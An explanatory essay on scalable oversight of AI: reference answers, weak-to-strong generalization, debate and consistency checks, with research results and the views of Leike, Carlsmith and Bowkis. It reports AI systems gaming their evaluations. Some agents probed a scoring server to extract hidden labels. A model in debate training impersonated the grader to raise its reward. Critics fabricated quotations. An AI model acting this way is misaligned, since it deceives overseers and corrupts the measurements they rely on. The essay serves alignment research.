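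A question's author can also choose the answer first and then write the question. For example, a programmer can decide that an imaginary drug reduces deaths by 12%, generate messy records for 100,000 imaginary patients, and ask a model to estimate the effect. The programmer knows the true effect without analysing the records, though the grader must still allow for chance variation in them. *DART* (2026), a paper on learning to solve logic problems, describes making problems harder by enlarging them or giving less information. Giving too little information can leave a problem with several correct answers. A Sudoku with fewer than 17 given digits always has more than one solution, so a grader with a single reference grid would reject the other correct ones.

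Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this method for oversight itself. One team has a model hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them, with the list of hidden errors as the reference. The method is limited because people build the problems they can think of, and a reviewer who finds planted errors may still miss natural ones. Many problems that are easy to build backwards from a known answer are also easy to check without a reference. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the result, but a grader can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them.

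Stronger models can write references cheaply, but GPT-4's faulty references for MT-Bench are a reason to check them. A developer who trusted a stronger model enough to skip the checks could use it as the grader instead. It makes more sense to have a model draft the references and experts check them. Without such checks, errors can build up when each generation of models writes references for the next. If each generation introduces errors into 3% of the references that were still correct, and nobody corrects any, about 26% are wrong after ten generations.

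Whether people can get enough references depends on which tasks are left out. If references cover 60% of a model's tasks and the model is right on 95% of those, its accuracy over all its tasks could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, because its accuracy on the other 40% is unknown. Narrowing that range requires evidence that performance carries over to the remaining tasks, which more references for the same kinds of task wouldn't provide.

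### Whether good behaviour carries over

Easy-to-hard generalization means training a model on easy problems, for which reliable references exist, in the hope that it will also improve on hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes Qwen models trained on 802 easier instances of a set of tasks. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning on example answers also improved performance on harder instances, such as plans with five steps instead of three. But when the same procedures were written in a different form, the training barely helped or made performance worse.

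*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. Models trained on the easier questions in a dataset did not consistently improve on the harder ones, and on one dataset, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. The two results may differ because a longer plan needs more of the same steps, whereas a harder exam question may need different knowledge. The tasks that overseers worry about are probably more like the exam questions.

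Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in the graders themselves. The graders they trained were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training.

Weak-to-strong generalization is about the quality of the labels a model learns from, rather than the difficulty of the questions. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment, which Burns and others introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on true labels and let it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, and a copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could have done. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

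PGR = (student − small model) / (copy trained on true labels − small model)

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the copy 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6.

A strong model can do better than the weak model that labels its training data because it has already learned a great deal. Suppose the weak model labels photographs of cats and dogs and gets one in five wrong at random. The strong model already has the concept of a cat, and that concept fits the labels better than anything else it has learned, so it learns to label cats correctly. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this under certain assumptions, showing that the weak labels bring out something the strong model learned before. But the strong model can also learn the weak model's consistent errors, such as labeling every fox as a dog.

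The results are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested 19 kinds of image corruption, and on 11 of them the student did worse than the small model that taught it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size, which is discouraging for oversight because the size gap is likely to grow.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the highest score. They gave the research problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to train a four-billion-parameter model to choose the better of two chatbot responses, using labels from a half-billion-parameter model. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

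Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and code, while the other worked for mathematics but failed on code. They also tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. So a method can recover nearly the whole gap in the setting where the agents developed it and still bring no clear benefit elsewhere.

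*Automated alignment researchers* (2026) reports better transfer. AI agents developed methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, on safety benchmarks. The best method for deception also made the model safer in a long conversation with an auditing model, and it remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger. This supports the third premise, although the audit is also a test that people designed, and a model could behave well in both tests and badly in use.

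Bowkis and colleagues object that researchers can't measure how well training carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. The developer can't check whether this worked without a way to tell good honesty tests from bad ones. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers could either understand generalization well enough to predict it or get better at evaluating the hard task. Researchers can practise evaluation on tasks that are hard for a non-expert but easy for an expert. The non-expert plays the overseer, and the expert's verdict shows whether the evaluation method worked.

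### What a matching answer leaves out

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A grader with the reference 1/4 would accept the first answer even though the method is invalid, and training would then reward that method.

Bad reasoning can produce a correct answer, and the usual reply to this objection is to ask more questions. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. This kind of cancelling works for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators, so a short test would expose it. Bad reasoning that usually gives wrong answers will lower a model's score even if the grader never reads the reasoning. But a test can't expose a method that fails only in situations the test leaves out.

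In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the PGR score stopped measuring what the researchers wanted when some agents used it to find the true labels. The researchers had removed these labels from the agents' workspaces, but agents could submit predictions to a server and get back a PGR. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the PGR rose, which told them the right labels for the five examples they were least sure of. Those predictions then matched the hidden references, but the matches were no evidence that a weak model can train a strong one. None of the researchers had predicted this, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, as they did.

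Many goals have no short answer. A patient may want an explanation that is accurate, kind and no longer than necessary, and a rubric captures only what its author thought of. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about safety. Researchers want to know whether an advanced model would behave well when it has real power, but they can only measure substitutes, such as its answers in honesty tests, and then have to judge how much those reveal.

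References can still cover many specific bad behaviours. Whether an agent deleted a file or inserted a malicious command is a question of fact, and a developer who built the temptation into the test knows what to look for. A model that passes a thousand such checks is safer to use than one that fails them. But the checks don't cover harms that nobody thought to list, and a more capable model has more ways to cause such harms.

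### Methods for tasks without references

In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker grader, a person or a model, decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, so the grader can follow an argument it couldn't have produced.

Whether debate helped in the 2024 studies depended on what the grader could see. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Khan and others found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the grader. Kenton and others found little or no benefit when the grader had all the information. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the grader lacked.

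Elasky and colleagues let the grader see everything. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model graded the answer as right or wrong. They compared this with letting the answerer argue for its own answer unopposed. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems itself, and how much the critic changed the grader's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers.

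| Answerer and critic | Grader | Task | Solved by answerer / grader | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

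The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. The gap was 8.5 points for the Qwen pair at the top of the table and 8.7 for the gpt-oss pair, which gained almost nothing. Debate helped when the critic was better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones and the grader checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The improvement also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one halved the top Qwen pair's gain to 7.3 points.

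Where debate helped, it cut false acceptances by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable, so a single critique is an alternative that takes less compute. However, Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described flaws that weren't there.

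Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had no reference answers. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the grader. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its responses included text that impersonated the grader or the critic, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising.

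When Kenton and colleagues also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the grader that solutions were wrong, accuracy stayed high for much longer. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with reference answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with references (2.1 of 4.7 points). The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without references can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

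The critic also learned to fool the grader. In early trials, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They suspect that without such limits, training by debate will normally teach models to exploit the grader. With an even weaker grader, the critic made up quotations and misrepresented the solution. Letting the answerer reply helped. This benefit from a reply differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding about extra rounds, perhaps because a very weak grader depends more on what the debaters say.

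People may benefit from debate more than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The experiments included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still close to guessing between two claims. Hearing from a single advocate did not raise accuracy. Among the model graders, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

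Another approach is to break a task into parts that are small enough to check. This works well for a long calculation, but some tasks don't divide into easy parts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely it was divided or how many AI debates they heard. People may be similarly unable to evaluate work that is far beyond them.

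Putting the parts back together can also produce a badly wrong conclusion, even if every part is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose the odds that the model is safe start at even and each paper alone would raise them to two to one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, it falls only to 33%.

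Consistency checks use the fact that true statements can't contradict one another. One method looks inside a model for a pattern of activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, since exactly one of them is true. But other properties can also take opposite values. If a prompt mentions that a character agrees with one of two solutions, the method could find a pattern that represents whether the character agrees instead of what is true.

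In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind and a detector trained on easy comparisons of numbers. Most methods picked up whether a political statement leaned left or right, even when the prompt asked whether it was true. Other tests used training examples that were nearly all correct, or mixed in questions with no factual answer. No method reliably did well, and combining methods only partly helped.

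### The references behind the experiments

Nearly all of these experiments had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues didn't use the references in debate training but did use them to measure accuracy. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because a program could check the answers, and their test of whether a critic will help requires knowing how often the critic is right. Zhou and colleagues hid the known answers from their graders to simulate having no references. Calculating PGR requires a copy of the strong model trained on true labels.

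In Canavan and colleagues' study, some of the methods themselves relied on the true labels. A fully unsupervised detector can separate statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so the researchers chose the assignment that scored better against the labels. They point out that nobody would have test labels for real tasks beyond human ability.

These experiments therefore show that a method works where references exist. The conclusion that it will also work elsewhere depends on the third premise again, this time applied to the oversight method instead of the model. For example, debate may improve verdicts on competition mathematics but fail on questions of research strategy, where Kenton and colleagues expect a grader to find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

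Leaving out the references doesn't solve this. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions for which even the debaters had no correct answer. This kind of experiment can measure which side persuades the grader, but not whether the grader became more accurate. References remain the best way to rule out bad methods, since a method that fails on questions with known answers deserves little trust on others. Success on those questions is weaker evidence, because the untested ones may be harder in ways that affect whether the method works.

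### A foundation or a way of avoiding the problem

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has long held the hopeful view. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including AI safety research. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people need only build a model that they can trust and that is as good as they are at safety research, then let it work on aligning a superintelligence. Experts could still read and understand that model's work. Much of the research also has measurable results, including PGR, so it could begin before anyone knows how to grade everything.

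On this view, matching is a useful foundation because it gives developers reliable measurements on some tasks, lets them discard oversight methods that don't work, and lets them check graders that have no references. Wen and colleagues' results support part of this, since AI agents made rapid progress on a research problem once it had a score.

Bowkis and colleagues think this plan could fail even if the AI researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Later experiments reveal such mistakes in most sciences, but in AI safety, people might discover one only after deploying a dangerous model. On this view, progress on tasks with references doesn't address the central problem of how to judge work when nobody knows the right answer, and it may make people overconfident about tasks without references.

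Carlsmith's position lies between these two. He expects experimental safety research to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, where people have a good record. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or deciding whether the evidence shows that a model is safe, because people can only think and argue about it. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances, but accepts that the final decision to trust it is partly a conceptual judgment.

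Both sides therefore agree that matching isn't enough for every task, but disagree about how much people can safely delegate before they have a better method. Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. His best guess is that the tasks of this kind that they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, the tasks that are easiest to find references for are poor practice for the ones where oversight matters most.
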